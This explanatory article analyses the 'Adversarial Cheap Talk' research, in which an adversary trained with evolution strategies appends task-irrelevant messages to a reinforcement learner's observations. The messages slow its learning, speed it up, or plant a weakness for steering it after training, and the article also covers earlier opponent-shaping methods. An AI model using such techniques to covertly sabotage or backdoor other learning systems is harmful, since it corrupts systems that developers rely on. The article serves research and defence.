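# Adversarial Cheap Talk: shaping a learning agent's training through messages alone

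## Opponent shaping, attacks on learners, and the question the paper asked

*Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for influencing a machine-learning system during training through messages alone. One program appended extra numbers to what another program observed while learning a task. The numbers had no effect on the task or its rewards, but a sender trained to choose them could slow the other program's learning, speed it up, or plant a weakness that let the sender steer it after training.

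"Adversarial Cheap Talk" calls the learning program the victim, even when the messages help it, and calls the sender the adversary. Its idea draws on an old model from economics and on newer machine learning research on steering how other agents learn. The paper contrasts this idea with earlier work on attacking learning agents, which it argues gave the attacker far too much power.

### Learning from reward

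In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Cartpole, one of the tasks in the 2023 experiments, is a standard small example in which the agent has to keep a pole hinged on a cart from falling over. At each time step, the agent observes the state, which consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of tipping. It then picks an action, a push to the left or right, and receives a reward of one point for each step the pole stays up. The dynamics of the environment, here the physics of the cart and pole, determine the next state. An episode is one attempt, from the first push until the pole falls or the time limit is reached.

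The rule by which the agent picks actions is its policy. In current work the policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, the parameters, written $\theta$. The agent's goal is a high expected return, which is the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\,\right]$$

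Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over episodes played with parameters $\theta$, and $\gamma \in [0, 1)$ sets how quickly future rewards lose weight. Training consists of repeatedly playing episodes, estimating the gradient of $J$ (the direction of parameter change that raises the return fastest), and moving $\theta$ slightly in that direction. A problem with these ingredients is called a Markov decision process (MDP).

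### Talk that costs nothing

Economists use "cheap talk" to mean communication that is "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable" (Farrell, 1987). *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the model behind most later work. In the model, a Sender knows something that a Receiver does not. The Sender sends a signal, and the Receiver then takes an action that determines how well both of them do. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium the Sender divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reveals only which interval the truth lies in.

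Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, uses a small example to show why exact honesty fails. The truth is 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. The Receiver wants an action equal to the truth, the Sender wants one that is 3/16 higher, and each loses the square of the distance from the action he wants. If the Receiver believed every report, a Sender who knew the truth was 0 would report 1/4, because an action of 1/4 misses his target by 1/16 and an action of 0 misses it by 3/16. A vaguer report, "lower half" or "upper half", can work in equilibrium if the four values have the right odds. The closer the two sides' interests, the more information the messages can convey. When their interests are exactly opposed, every equilibrium gives both sides the payoff they would get from babbling, which means sending messages that contain no information.

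Crawford and Sobel's theory assumes a Receiver who works out what a message means given the Sender's motives. A neural network in training doesn't do this. It adjusts its parameters in response to whatever numbers it receives. The theory therefore doesn't rule out the 2023 result, although it appears to. In the hostile version of the experiment, the adversary's goal is the exact opposite of the victim's, and the victim already observes the whole state of the task, so the adversary has no facts to reveal or withhold. Opponent shaping studies whether someone else can exploit the way a learner adjusts its parameters.

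### Opponent shaping

Shaping an opponent means choosing one's own behaviour for its effect on how the other agent learns. The word "opponent" is used loosely, since both agents may gain from cooperating. Most of the early experiments used the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect, knowing what each did in the last round. Each player scores -1 if both cooperate and -2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 0 and the cooperator scores -3.

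An ordinary learner treats the other player as a fixed part of the environment. Write $V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2)$ for agent 1's expected return when the two agents have parameters $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$. Agent 1 then updates by

$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta\, \nabla_{\theta^1} V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2)$$

with $\delta$ as the step size. Researchers call this naive learning, and two naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma nearly always end up defecting for good. Each is right that defection pays against the other's current policy. Neither takes into account that the other will learn from what it does.

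Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, changed what the agent tries to improve. Their method, LOLA, which they presented at a conference in 2018, starts by predicting the other agent's next learning step on the assumption that the other is naive: $\Delta\theta^2 = \eta\, \nabla_{\theta^2} V^2(\theta^1, \theta^2)$. Agent 1 then works to raise $V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2)$, its own return as it would be after that step. For a small step this is roughly $V^1 + (\Delta\theta^2)^T \nabla_{\theta^2} V^1$. Taking the derivative with respect to $\theta^1$, and keeping in the second part only the effect that runs through $\Delta\theta^2$, gives the LOLA update:

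$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta\, \nabla_{\theta^1} V^1 + \delta\eta\, \left(\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1\right)^T \nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2$$

The first gradient term is the naive one. OpenAI's *Learning to model other minds* (2017), which announced the method, explains the extra term with two agents, Alice and Bob. One factor measures how Alice's return depends on a change in Bob's policy, and the other measures how Bob's learning step depends on Alice's policy. Alice can use their product to steer Bob's next learning step in her favour. In the prisoner's dilemma, the extra term gives her a reason to punish defection and reward cooperation, which the naive gradient does not.

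It worked well in that game. Over 50 training runs with exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the other's last move) 81% of the time, compared with 21% for naive pairs. The LOLA pairs had an average reward of -1.06 per round, compared with -1.98 for naive pairs.

LOLA's weaknesses soon became apparent. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, a 2022 conference talk by Lu, Willi and colleagues, described it as "myopic", "inconsistent" and "unstable". LOLA looks only one learning step ahead, so it cannot plan an influence that takes many updates to produce a benefit.

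LOLA also assumes a naive opponent, which is false whenever two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (Willi et al., 2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent acts as though it could shape the other without having to adapt in turn. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher et al., 2018) includes a game in which two LOLA agents can settle only on outcomes that leave both worse off, whatever the learning rate. In the game of chicken, two drivers head for each other. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 1 point, and each driver loses 100 in a crash. LOLA tends to go straight, which works well against most learners, but two LOLA agents average about -86 points.

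The third complaint is that the second derivatives in LOLA's extra term are noisy when the agent has to estimate them from sampled play. OpenAI conceded in its announcement that the method needed large batches of data and a lot of memory and computation. In its basic form, LOLA also needs to know the opponent's parameters. Foerster and colleagues tried estimating them from the opponent's behaviour instead, in a grid game where a player loses 2 points when the other player takes a coin of their colour. With the estimated parameters, the share of collected coins that matched the agent's own colour fell from around 80% to around 60%.

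*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022), the paper that accompanied the talk, dropped the derivatives through the opponent. It treated a whole episode as a single move in a larger game, where the state is both agents' current policies, a move is the choice of a policy for the next episode, and the reward is the return from that episode. Between moves the opponent learns as it normally does. The shaper, M-FOS, can use any general-purpose optimiser to maximise its total return over the whole sequence, which was 100 episodes in the prisoner's dilemma. It therefore needs no model of the opponent's learning rule and can give up return in early episodes to gain more later. M-FOS still observed the opponent's latest policy directly in the small matrix games, but had only the record of past play in the coin game.

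Against a naive learner, M-FOS averaged -0.51 and the learner -2.14, worse than the -2 it could have had by defecting throughout. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner became cooperative, then alternated between exploiting it and defecting outright. The learner scored so low because it updated too slowly to keep up with these changes.

That win might only show that slow learners lose, so another experiment used an opponent without the handicap. Before each episode, this opponent could see the policy M-FOS was about to use, and it ran a thousand steps of gradient ascent to find a near-best response. M-FOS still averaged -0.71, where mutual cooperation gives each player -1. Its policy was close to what game theorists call zero-determinant extortion, which William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. The Cooperative AI Foundation's article *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent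 Shaping* explains that the extorter always punishes defection but only usually repays cooperation. Full cooperation remains the other side's best reply, and the extorter gains from the cooperation it doesn't repay. The opponent's weakness here is that it responds perfectly to the current policy but doesn't account for the possibility that holding out might make M-FOS change that policy.

M-FOS also exploited LOLA, scoring -0.73 to LOLA's -2.09, when it was trained with a genetic algorithm, which tries random variations and keeps the best. When it was trained with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimisation), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that follows gradients, both scored about -1. The researchers ran both optimisers and reported the better result. Whether M-FOS exploits its partners also depends on its reward. When the researchers rewarded it for the average score of all players, it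 shaped its partners into full cooperation, according to the foundation's article.

### What earlier attackers could touch

If a rival can shape a learner for its own benefit, so can an attacker. By 2023, many papers had studied attacks on reinforcement learners, which can be grouped by when they happen. Test-time attacks target an agent whose parameters no longer change, while train-time attacks target one that is still learning, sometimes to plant a backdoor, a response that a chosen input can trigger later. Attacks also differ in what the attacker can tamper with.

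| Kind of attack | When it acts | What the attacker may touch |
|---|---|---|
| Distorting what the agent sees | Test-time | Any part of the observations |
| Playing against the agent | Test-time | The environment, through the attacker's own moves |
| Pushing the agent around while it learns | Train-time | The dynamics |
| Backdoor through corrupted data | Train-time | Observations and rewards |
| Backdoor through another player's behaviour | Train-time | The environment, through that player's moves |
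| Cheap talk | Both | Only extra features appended to the observations |

Lu and colleagues objected that most of this access is unrealistic, and that some of it makes the attack trivial. Their example is the video game Pong, where an attacker who can alter any part of the picture can hide the ball. Nobody could play the game then, so the agent's failure doesn't show anything about how it learns. They made a similar complaint about attackers with access to a trained victim's parameters, who can look for inputs unlike anything the victim met in training. It is no surprise that such inputs cause trouble. The Pong argument seems weaker against attacks that allow only slight changes to the picture, because the ball stays in view, but the attacker still needs control over everything the agent sees.

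Real attackers may have much less control. The paper's examples are someone who rents a billboard that will appear in the background of self-driving footage, someone who adds arbitrary tags to content that a recommender system trains on, and a trader who places orders too far from the current price to be filled. These features should not matter to the task, but developers often leave such features in the data and rely on training to determine which ones are relevant.

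Foerster explained the step from M-FOS to these neglected features in a podcast interview, TalkRL's *Jakob Foerster on Multi-Agent learning, Cooperation vs Competition, Emergent Communication, Zero-shot coordination*. Researchers already knew that an agent could shape a learner by acting in the same environment, as M-FOS does. But changing the world is expensive, and so is paying people, so he wanted the most restricted setting in which influence was still possible, one where the shaper could only set bits that nobody cares about. According to an abstract on OxTalks, Oxford University's listing of talks, he presented the first cheap talk results as the sequel to M-FOS, and the shaper could either support a learner or interfere with it.

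Lu and colleagues ended the 2022 conference talk with two questions for future work. The first was whether M-FOS could generalise to new opponents and environments. The second, which was the starting point for this project, was whether M-FOS could learn to influence other learning agents over a cheap talk channel, without affecting the dynamics of the environment.

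## What the adversary may do and how it is trained

To test whether messages alone could shape a learner, Lu and colleagues defined a Cheap Talk MDP, which adds to an ordinary MDP a set $M$ of possible messages, a function $f$ that maps each state to a message, and a goal for the adversary, who chooses $f$. In state $s$ the victim observes the pair $(s, f(s))$ and draws its action from $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s, f(s))$. In Cartpole the state has four numbers and the message has two, so the victim's network has six inputs, although the four state values would be enough.

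The talk is cheap because the environment ignores it. Write $P$ for the probabilities of the next state and $R$ for the reward. For any state $s$, action $a$ and two messages $m$ and $m'$,

$$P(\cdot \mid s, m, a) = P(\cdot \mid s, m', a), \qquad R(s, m, a) = R(s, m', a)$$

A message can therefore have an effect only through the victim's response to it. The adversary's rule for choosing messages is a small neural network, $f_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$. The adversary's goal can be anything, such as $-J$ if it is hostile, $J$ if it is an ally, or something unrelated to the victim's task.

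Lu and colleagues list five things the adversary cannot do:

1. It cannot hide the state. The message comes on top of $s$, and the victim still observes all of $s$.
2. It cannot alter the dynamics or the rewards, because of the two equations above.
3. It cannot see the victim's actions or parameters, because the state is the only input to $f$.
4. It cannot add randomness. The rule $f$ is deterministic, so all the chance in the problem comes from the task and from the victim's own policy.
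5. It cannot change $f$ during a run. A victim that returns to a state late in training finds the same message there as at the start.

The state partly reflects the victim's past actions, which slightly weakens the third limit. For example, the cart's speed depends on earlier pushes. But $f$ has no memory, so it cannot compare two successive states to determine which push came between them.

The fifth limit prevents the adversary from using an easy way to confuse a learner, repeatedly changing what its inputs mean. Lu and colleagues also defend the limit as practical, because an attacker varying the messages over time would have to know when training began and how far it had progressed, while an attacker using a fixed rule would not.

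"Adversarial Cheap Talk" calls its setting minimal and considers whether the adversary could be weaker still. Without the channel, the adversary would have no influence, and if it couldn't see the state, it could only send one constant message. The researchers saw no reason to cap the number of messages, so "minimal" describes the kind of access, not the amount. In a simplified version of the video game Breakout, the adversary could set 32 numbers in addition to the 400 that described the state.

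### Learners that the messages cannot influence

Lu and colleagues proved in their Proposition 1 that, under these limits, the adversary has no influence on a tabular learner, which stores a separate entry for every observation. The result requires the learner to start with the same policy for every message, $\pi_0(\cdot \mid s, m) = \pi_0(\cdot \mid s, m')$.

The proof compares two victims with the same learning rule. Victim V trains with message function $f$ and victim W with a different one, $g$. The claim is that at every stage $t$ of training, and in every state $s$,

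$$\pi^V_t(\cdot \mid s, f(s)) = \pi^W_t(\cdot \mid s, g(s))$$

At $t = 0$ this is the starting condition. If it holds at stage $t$, the two victims choose each action with the same probability in every state. The messages don't affect the environment's transitions or rewards, so any sequence of states, actions and rewards is equally likely for V and for W.

Given one such sequence, V updates the entries $(s, f(s))$ for the states it visited, and W updates the entries $(s, g(s))$. The old contents and the rewards match, so the new contents match too. Entries for other messages don't affect these updates, because V only ever observes $s$ with $f(s)$. The claim therefore holds at stage $t + 1$ and, by induction, throughout training, so V and W earn the same returns whatever $f$ and $g$ are.

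The argument fails at the update step when the policy is a neural network. The network has no separate entry for each observation, so an update for one observation also changes the policy at others, and the messages affect how much it changes.

Proposition 1 also assumes that the adversary uses the same $f$ throughout training and testing. Suppose the adversary trains a tabular victim with $f$ and switches to $g$ at test-time. Where $g(s)$ differs from $f(s)$, the victim looks up $(s, g(s))$, an entry that was never updated in training, and falls back on its starting policy. The adversary could therefore influence the victim by deciding, state by state, whether it uses what it has learned, though this is cruder than planting a chosen behaviour.

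Proposition 2 concerns any victim, tabular or not, whose learning algorithm comes with a guarantee that it will reach an optimal policy in every MDP. Such a victim also reaches an optimal policy in a Cheap Talk MDP, and earns the same return as it would have without the channel. The first half is immediate, because a Cheap Talk MDP is an MDP whose states happen to be pairs $(s, f(s))$. For the second half, let $Q(s, a)$ be the best return available after taking action $a$ in state $s$ of the original problem. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits that return into the next reward and the best that can follow:

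$$Q(s, a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')\,\right]$$

With messages, the corresponding quantity $\tilde{Q}$ satisfies

$$\tilde{Q}(s, f(s), a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} \tilde{Q}(s', f(s'), a')\,\right]$$

The message affects neither the reward $r$ nor the next state $s'$, so both equations average over the same rewards and next states and differ only in their labels. With bounded rewards and $\gamma < 1$, the equation has only one solution, so $\tilde{Q}(s, f(s), a) = Q(s, a)$. The message therefore leaves the best actions and the best return unchanged.

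This guarantee gives victims limited protection. Lu and colleagues write on their project page that the adversary cannot influence any agent with an optimal convergence guarantee, but that is stronger than what they proved. Proposition 2 covers where such an agent ends up, but not how long it takes to get there, and they accept in the paper that messages may slow its learning considerably. A long-run guarantee would do little for a Cartpole victim anyway, because its training consisted of only 32 updates. The victims in the experiments are neural networks trained with PPO, which have no such guarantee.

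### How a message carries learning from one state to another

A small calculation shows what a table prevents. It is an illustration, not one of the paper's experiments. A learner estimates the value of two states, A and B, and the true value of each is 1. Its estimate is a sum with one weight for A, one for B and one for the message:

$$v(\text{A}) = w_A + w_m\, m_A, \qquad v(\text{B}) = w_B + w_m\, m_B$$

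All weights start at 0 and the step size is 0.1. The learner first updates at A. Its estimate is 0 and the truth is 1, so the error is 1. The weight $w_A$ rises to 0.1 and $w_m$ becomes $0.1\, m_A$. The learner has not visited B, but its estimate for B is now $0.1\, m_A m_B$. An update at B then changes the estimate for A in the same way.

| Learner and messages | B after the update at A | A after the further update at B | B after the further update at B |
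|---|---|---|---|
| Table, any fixed messages | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Linear, both messages 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Linear, both messages +1 | +0.1 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Linear, A's +1 and B's -1 | -0.1 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

When the messages match, each update also improves the estimate for the other state, and the learner gets nearly three times as far in two steps. If the messages are opposed, the update at A moves B's estimate in the wrong direction, and the update at B then reduces A's estimate from 0.2 to 0.09. The messages have these effects even though they convey no facts about the task.

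In the last row, the opposed messages caused interference, yet the learner finished no worse off than with messages of 0, because the extra weight also made each correction larger. An adversary therefore has to find messages that do net harm over a whole training run, not just ones that make updates interfere with each other. A neural network has too many interacting parameters for anyone to work out such messages by hand, so Lu and colleagues searched for them.

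### Searching without derivatives

The search algorithm, Adversarial Cheap Talk (ACT), treats a victim's entire training run as one evaluation of the adversary, with a resulting score $F(\phi)$. The usual way to improve $\phi$ would be to differentiate $F$, but that requires backpropagating through thousands of updates to the victim, which Lu and colleagues describe as cumbersome or outright intractable. They instead used evolution strategies (ES), an old family of methods that *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) had revived for training neural networks.

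ES adds random noise to the parameters and looks at what happens to the score. Let $\epsilon$ be a list of independent draws from a standard normal distribution, one per parameter, and let $\sigma$ set the size of the noise. In place of $F(\phi)$, ES improves its average over noisy copies of $\phi$. This average is smooth even where $F$ is not, and its gradient has a convenient form:

$$\nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\left[F(\phi + \sigma\epsilon)\right] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\left[F(\phi + \sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon\right]$$

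The right-hand side contains no derivative of $F$. To estimate it, one draws $N$ noise vectors, scores the $N$ copies and averages the vectors, each weighted by its score. The parameters then move a small step of size $\alpha$ in that direction:

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi + \frac{\alpha}{N\sigma} \sum_{n=1}^{N} F(\phi + \sigma\epsilon_n)\,\epsilon_n$$

The noise averages to zero, so subtracting $F(\phi)$ from every score leaves the expected result unchanged. Each term then becomes $\epsilon$ multiplied by $(F(\phi + \sigma\epsilon) - F(\phi))/\sigma$, which is roughly the slope of $F$ in the random direction $\epsilon$. Salimans and colleagues also scored every noise vector together with its negative, $-\epsilon$, to reduce the variance of the estimate.

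ES suits this problem because it needs only one number per run, however long the run. Salimans and colleagues showed that the variance of an ordinary policy gradient grows almost in proportion to the number of time steps, and that ES avoids this growth. However, ES requires many evaluations. In the worst case, the number of optimization steps it needs grows in proportion to the number of parameters, though the Cartpole adversary, with two hidden layers of 64 units, had only a few thousand parameters.

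More recent work suggests that ES can handle much larger networks. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found that when they fine-tuned language models with ES, the parent kept improving from one step to the next even though every noisy copy could score worse than it did. Salimans and colleagues had thought it crucial that some copies beat the original. The ES formula helps explain the result, because the update direction depends on how the copies compare with one another. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) applies a streamlined form of ES to language models with up to 14 billion parameters. The size of the adversary's network is therefore unlikely to be what limits ACT. The main computational burden is training a victim from scratch for each evaluation of the adversary.

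### One generation of the algorithm

The version of ACT that influences training, Algorithm 1 in the paper, has an inner loop that trains victims and an outer loop that improves the adversary:

1. Set $c = 1$ for an ally or $c = -1$ for a hostile adversary, and initialise $\phi$.
2. Begin a generation by drawing $N$ noise vectors and forming $N$ candidate adversaries, $\phi_n = \phi + \sigma\epsilon_n$.
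3. For each candidate, create a new victim with fresh parameters $\theta$ and start an empty list of rewards.
4. Reset the environment and play an episode. At each step the victim observes $(s, f_{\phi_n}(s))$ and samples an action, the environment returns a reward and the next state, and the reward goes on the list.
5. Update $\theta$ with PPO, which limits how far any one update can move the policy, to raise the victim's own return $J$. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for $E$ episodes.
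6. Score the candidate as $c$ times the sum of the rewards on the list, divided by their number.
7. Once all $N$ candidates have scores, update $\phi$ with ES and return to step 2 with new victims.

ES always maximises its objective, so only the sign of $c$ determines whether the adversary is trained to help or harm the victim. The victim's objective is the same in both cases.

The score covers the whole training run, not just the finished policy, so a hostile adversary gains from any delay, even if the victim eventually masters the task. Proposition 2 leaves such delays possible.

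The pseudocode divides the victim's total reward by the number of steps. Standard Cartpole gives a reward of 1 per step, so every candidate's victim would average exactly 1, and ES could not distinguish between candidates. The experiments presumably averaged over episodes in that task.

Lu and colleagues trained a second message function jointly with the first and swapped it in once the victim's parameters were fixed, to steer the victim after training.

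### What changed from LOLA and M-FOS

ACT belongs to the same line of research as LOLA and M-FOS, but its adversary observes less than either and acts by different means.

| | LOLA | M-FOS | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the shaper observes | The opponent's parameters, or an estimate of them from its behaviour | The opponent's policy in matrix games, past play in the coin game | The current state of the task |
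| Means of influence | Its own moves in the game | Its own moves in the game | Messages appended to the victim's observations |
| Horizon | One learning step | 100 opponent updates in matrix games, 16 in the coin game | A full training run: 32 updates in Cartpole, 1,024 in Breakout |
| Response to the other's progress | Recomputes its update at each step | Can choose a new policy after each episode | None |

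ACT takes its outer loop from M-FOS. *Leading the Pack* (2023), which extends shaping to games with more than two players, describes the common pattern. During a trial, which is a full series of episodes, the shaper adds each game to its memory, but it updates its parameters only after the trial ends. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) applies the same pattern to language models, storing the memory as a written summary in the prompt. ACT's adversary is also updated between trials, but it has no memory.

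An ACT adversary cannot plan a change of course like M-FOS's switch from tit-for-tat to exploitation, because it must use the same message function throughout the victim's training. It can track the victim's progress only indirectly, through the states the victim reaches. When the task is balancing a pole, for example, a beginner's pole soon tips fast while a better player's stays near upright, and $f$ can send different messages in the two situations.

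### The cost of not seeing the parameters

Unlike LOLA, ACT never looks inside a victim, but its adversary trains on a very large number of similarly built victims before it meets its final one. For Cartpole, Lu and colleagues could train 8,192 PPO agents at once on a single V100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) from 2017. Over 1,024 generations they trained 8,388,608 agents from scratch, in 2 hours on four V100s. The longest job, test-time steering of a simulated robot arm in the Reacher task, took 20 hours on the same hardware. They reached these speeds by writing both PPO and the environments in Jax, a software library that let the entire training process run on the GPU.

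To do the same, an attacker would need a simulator of the victim's task, a good idea of its network and learning algorithm, and access to the rewards that the practice victims earn. So ACT requires the ability to reproduce learners like the victim, rather than access to the victim's own parameters. This is easy for a public benchmark and a standard algorithm, but it looks much harder for the recommender systems and self-driving cars that Lu and colleagues give as motivation. The Cartpole victims took about 3 milliseconds of GPU time each. If a victim took one GPU-hour to train, the same number of runs would take a single GPU about 958 years. An attacker might manage with far fewer runs, or with stand-ins that take less compute to train, but stand-ins would work only if the messages learned on them also worked on the real victim.

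The victim's learning algorithm is easy to swap because ES uses only the score from the inner loop. The project's online *Submission Appendix* includes preliminary Cartpole runs in which the victims learned with DQN instead of PPO. DQN estimates the value of each action and picks the action with the highest value.

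## What the messages did to the learner

Lu and colleagues tried ACT on Cartpole, Pendulum, Reacher and the simplified Breakout. In Pendulum the victim swings a rod upright and holds it there, and in Reacher it moves a simulated robot arm to a target. The Breakout version comes from MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games played on a 10-by-10 grid.

| Task | Numbers in the state | Numbers in the message | Message as a share of the victim's input |
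|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 4 | 2 | 33% |
| Pendulum | 3 | 2 | 40% |
| Reacher | 10 | 4 | 29% |
| MinAtar Breakout | 400 | 32 | 7% |

These small tasks were chosen partly because ACT has to train many victims. In three of them, the messages make up more than a quarter of what the victim observes. Breakout is the better test of whether a few irrelevant features can matter among many relevant ones.

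### Slower and faster learning

Lu and colleagues compared victims that had a trained adversary or a trained ally with two control groups. One control group received only zeros, so its networks had the same number of inputs but the extra ones carried no information. The other received messages from a function with random parameters. These messages varied with the state but weren't optimised for any purpose. If the trained adversary had done no more harm than the random one, the harm could have come simply from irrelevant inputs making learning harder.

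As expected, victims trained with the hostile adversary learned less well than the controls, and those trained with the ally learned better.

Random messages are not quite a neutral baseline, though. A random message function is fixed for the whole run, so it links some states and separates others, as the hand-picked messages did in the earlier two-state example, but by accident. Whether this helps or hurts depends on the task. The researchers examined random messages in Pendulum separately. The all-zero group is the safer reference for how a victim behaves without influence.

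The error bars on the curves show the standard error over 10 victims, all trained with the same adversary. They indicate how reliably one adversary affects new victims, but not how reliably ACT produces a good adversary. ES is itself a random search, so a second search might find a stronger or weaker message function. Estimating that variation would have meant repeating the outer loop several times for each task.

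Videos on the project page give some idea of what the harmed victims learned. The Cartpole victim could balance the pole but often ran into the edge of the track before the 200-step limit. The Pendulum victim spun the rod instead of balancing it, and the Reacher victim also spun instead of moving toward the target. With an ally, the victims performed all three tasks as intended. Lu and colleagues say the harmed victims appear to have found a locally optimal strategy, one that small changes do not improve even though a much better strategy exists.

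"Adversarial Cheap Talk" also notes that the messages and the victims' actions look highly correlated in the videos, and takes this as a sign of influence. This is weak evidence, because the message and any sensible action both depend on the state, so they would tend to be correlated even if the victim ignored the channel. The comparison with the control groups is much stronger evidence.

### Does the adversary work through interference?

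The researchers attribute the harm to catastrophic interference, in which learning in one situation undoes what a network has learned for another. To look for it in Cartpole, they took each victim's stored experience from before training had converged and sorted it into 10 bins by time step within the episode. They then computed the update that the victim would make from each bin alone and compared the updates.

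The reason for comparing them is a short piece of calculus. Let $L_i(\theta)$ be the victim's training objective on the experience in bin $i$, and let $g_i$ be its gradient. If the victim takes a small step of size $\alpha$ along $g_i$, the objective on another bin $j$ changes by roughly

$$L_j(\theta + \alpha g_i) - L_j(\theta) \approx \alpha\, g_i^T g_j$$

The product is positive when the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, and learning from bin $i$ then also helps with bin $j$. If they point in opposing directions, improving on one bin makes the learner worse on the other.

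Updates from early in the episode could conflict with later ones when the adversary was hostile, but were positively correlated with them when it was an ally. The online *Submission Appendix* contains corresponding plots for Reacher and Pendulum.

This is what we would expect if interference caused the harm, but it does not establish that it did. One gap is that updates can conflict without leaving the learner worse off, as happened with the two-state learner from the previous section. With opposed messages, its update directions at A and B are $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(0, 1, -1)$. Their dot product is $-1$, so they would count as conflicting under the test, yet that learner finished no worse off than the one whose messages were all 0.

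Some of the measured conflict between updates might also be a result of poor learning rather than its cause. By the time the researchers computed the updates, the victims with the adversary and those with the ally had different parameters and had visited different states. When a Cartpole victim is failing, the pole tips and the cart drifts towards the edge. These states may call for updates that conflict with the ones from the start of the episode, whatever the messages are.

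On the project page, Lu and colleagues argue by elimination that any effect of the messages must come from failures in the victim's function approximation or its learning algorithm. Their propositions support a similar claim, since messages under the same limits have no effect on a tabular learner. But function approximation can fail in several ways. Messages might push a network's internal units into a range where they barely respond to the state, or lead the victim into an early habit that keeps it from gathering useful experience. The elimination argument doesn't distinguish these from interference.

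*On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* (Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020), which inspired the gradient test, had stronger evidence for its own case. It studied agents trained without an adversary. In Montezuma's Revenge, one agent got stuck at a score of 6,600. A fresh agent then started from the point where the first had stopped. It had the same architecture but separate parameters, so nothing it learned could disturb the first agent's knowledge. The fresh agent reliably got further, reaching scores as high as 14,500, and did equally well whether it began with the first agent's parameters or random ones.

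Fedus and colleagues tested whether more training time or a larger network would have the same effect, but neither took the original agent past 6,600. Across the full set of Atari games, the median improvement was 25.0% from handing over to a second learner and 3.3% from doubling the original agent's training.

Fedus and colleagues also measured interference more directly. They divided each game into segments by score, trained the agent on one segment, and checked how its prediction errors changed in the others. In Pong, learning about one segment generally improved predictions in the others. In Montezuma's Revenge and Breakout, it usually made them worse. The second learner had helped little in Pong, which fits the explanation, because there was little interference for it to remove.

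The second learner is an intervention that removes the suspected cause, and performance improves. Lu and colleagues made no comparable intervention, such as shielding a victim from interference while leaving the adversary's messages in place. Fedus and colleagues also used agents that learn action values from a store of past experience, whereas the cheap talk victims used PPO, so the earlier result may not apply to them. It does show that interference within a single game is common and can hold an agent back substantially. Interference is therefore a plausible thing for an adversary to exploit and probably the best available explanation, with the gradient test as supporting evidence.

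### An adversary that trains alongside its victim

ACT's adversary is fixed before the victim starts learning. Lu and colleagues also tested a more obvious approach, in which the adversary responds to the victim as it learns. They used RARL (robust adversarial reinforcement learning), an existing method that trains an agent and an adversary against each other. In the original method, the adversary applies physical forces to the agent to make it robust. Here it could only send messages, but it could keep updating them during the victim's training, which the rules of the Cheap Talk MDP don't allow ACT to do.

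The extra freedom did not help it. The victim learned to ignore the RARL adversary's messages.

The likely reason is the difference between naive learners and opponent shapers. A RARL adversary looks for messages that hurt the victim as it currently is. The victim's next updates then make it less sensitive to those messages, and the adversary has to start again. ACT scores its adversary on the whole training run, so a message that has no immediate effect but disrupts learning later can still score well.

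The comparison is somewhat uneven, however. RARL was designed for an adversary that can influence the environment, which cheap talk doesn't allow. RARL's adversary also learns while facing a single victim, whereas ACT's Cartpole adversary had already trained on more than eight million. The result shows that adapting to the current victim is not enough, but we can't tell from it how much of ACT's advantage comes from looking further ahead and how much comes from having trained so much more.

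Lu and colleagues also varied the attack in appendices, using channels of different sizes and an adversary that perturbs the victim's existing inputs instead of adding new ones. The perturbing adversary is no longer limited to cheap talk. It can obscure the true state, so the two propositions don't apply to it, and any harm it causes might come from missing information rather than from how the victim learns. The evidence for the paper's main claim therefore comes from the experiments with appended messages.

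### How an ally helps

One easy strategy for an ally is to work out the right action in each state and put it in the message, so that the victim only has to learn to copy it. This would help the victim, but it would show little about shaping a learner, since the ally would just be solving the task on the victim's behalf.

To check whether the ally was only passing on a good policy, the researchers replaced its messages with the outputs of a policy already trained on the task. Victims learned better with the ally's messages, so the ally was doing something more useful than that.

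Lu and colleagues interpret the ally's messages as useful features, meaning quantities computed from the state that make the task easier for a network to learn. The gradient test is consistent with this, because a feature that means the same thing throughout an episode would let early and late updates reinforce each other. The way the ally was selected may also matter. ACT scored how quickly new victims improved, so it chose messages that suit a newly initialised network. A trained policy's outputs are good answers, but their scale and shape were not chosen for that purpose.

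The ally's successful messages may well have carried knowledge about the task. The function that produced them was found by searching over a great many training runs, and it may have absorbed much of what the victims learned in those runs. A victim observes the full state, but at the start of training it doesn't know which combinations of the state's numbers matter, and the ally's messages can provide that information.

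### Steering the victim after training

In the experiments so far, the adversary tried to influence how well the victim learned. In the remaining experiments, the adversary lets the victim learn its task, then uses the message channel to make it do something else.

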